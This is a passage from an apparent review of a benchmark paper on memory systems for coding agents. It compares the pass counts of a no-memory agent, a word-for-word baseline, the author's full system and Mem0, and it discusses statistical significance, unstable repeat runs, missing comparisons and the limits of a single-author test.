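| Word-for-word baseline | 89 | 82 | 82 |
| Full system | 95 | 83 | 72 |
| Mem0, storing text unchanged | 20 | 97 | 94 |

All three memory systems beat the no-memory agent by far more than chance allows, with corrected $p$-values of 0.0013 or less. This is the follow-up's main positive finding, though a modest one. The no-memory agent was almost certain to fail most tasks, because an agent can hardly produce a random string it has never seen. The result confirms that the facts reach the agent through its memory and that the oracles detect them, but it doesn't show that the benchmark can rank good memory systems.

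The repeat run gives reason to doubt such a ranking. On the same tasks, the full system's count fell by 12 and the baseline's by seven, and both drops were larger than the lead of six runs in the main test. Mem0's lead over the baseline, 97 to 82, has an uncorrected $p$-value of 0.027, but $p$ rose to 0.22 when the author reduced each task to the majority result of its three runs. The author therefore doesn't claim that Mem0 is better.

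Mem0's result changed much more. It scored no better than having no memory in the main test, but had the highest count in the follow-up. The paper doesn't establish why. The main test may have connected to Mem0 incorrectly, since the follow-up added checks that every product had to pass before its runs began. The company may instead have changed its service. Whatever the cause, anyone who ranked products by the main test would probably have reported a false loss for Mem0.

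The author traced one failure of Mem0's normal setting in the first version of the benchmark. The language model that extracted the facts had replaced an ordinary hyphen with a slightly different character. The agent retrieved the right memory, copied the wrong character into its code and failed. This fault matters to a programmer who needs exact strings, but it would hardly matter to someone using Mem0 to remember a customer's preferences.

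Five of the eight planned comparisons never took place. Mem0's normal setting failed a check that it supplied the same memory text each time, and two versions of another product, Supermemory, still failed after all the repairs the rules allowed. The author kept the missing comparisons in the statistical correction, each with a $p$-value of 1, so that the correction wouldn't become more lenient just because some products didn't work. A missing comparison is not a loss for the product, so the follow-up provides no evidence about how well Supermemory remembers.

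### How far one author's test can go

One person designed the tasks, the system and the simple baselines, and knew from the first version which kinds of task favored the system and which favored the baselines. The paper says this could have tempted its author to write tasks that punish word-for-word storage. The frozen rules limit that temptation, but the evidence that they came first is mainly the project's own records.

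The tasks may favour the baseline instead. In the first version, 18 of the 22 tasks needed a fact that appeared word for word in an earlier session. The larger version limits these exact-recall tasks to 18 of 60, but they still supplied 48 of the baseline's 89 passes. The baseline also receives the important event already separated from the rest of the session, whereas in ordinary work nobody marks what will matter later. Much of the baseline's strength may come from this separation, since a simple method that had to search the raw session records passed only 21 runs, the same as no memory. The full system gets the same help, and so did Mem0 when it stored the event text unchanged.

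Some failures may have nothing to do with memory. The rules required the no-memory agent to pass at least 80% of the first two sessions, to show that it could do the coding. It passed 287 of 360, one fewer than required. Agents also couldn't run the projects' tests while they worked, which made them weaker than the coding agents most developers use.

All the results come from one model. The author planned to repeat the main comparison with a second model, GLM-5.2, but it did too poorly in a short trial. Under the rules, the author was next supposed to try Kimi K2.7, and after that another leading model, but dropped the repetition instead. The paper therefore makes no claim about other models.

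Other researchers can recalculate the published statistics from the released summaries. They can't rescore the agents' work, because the public files leave out the oracles and reference solutions to keep the answers secret. They could make a new version of the benchmark by filling the blanks in the task drafts with new random strings. Running it would show whether the full system's small lead appears when someone else does the testing.
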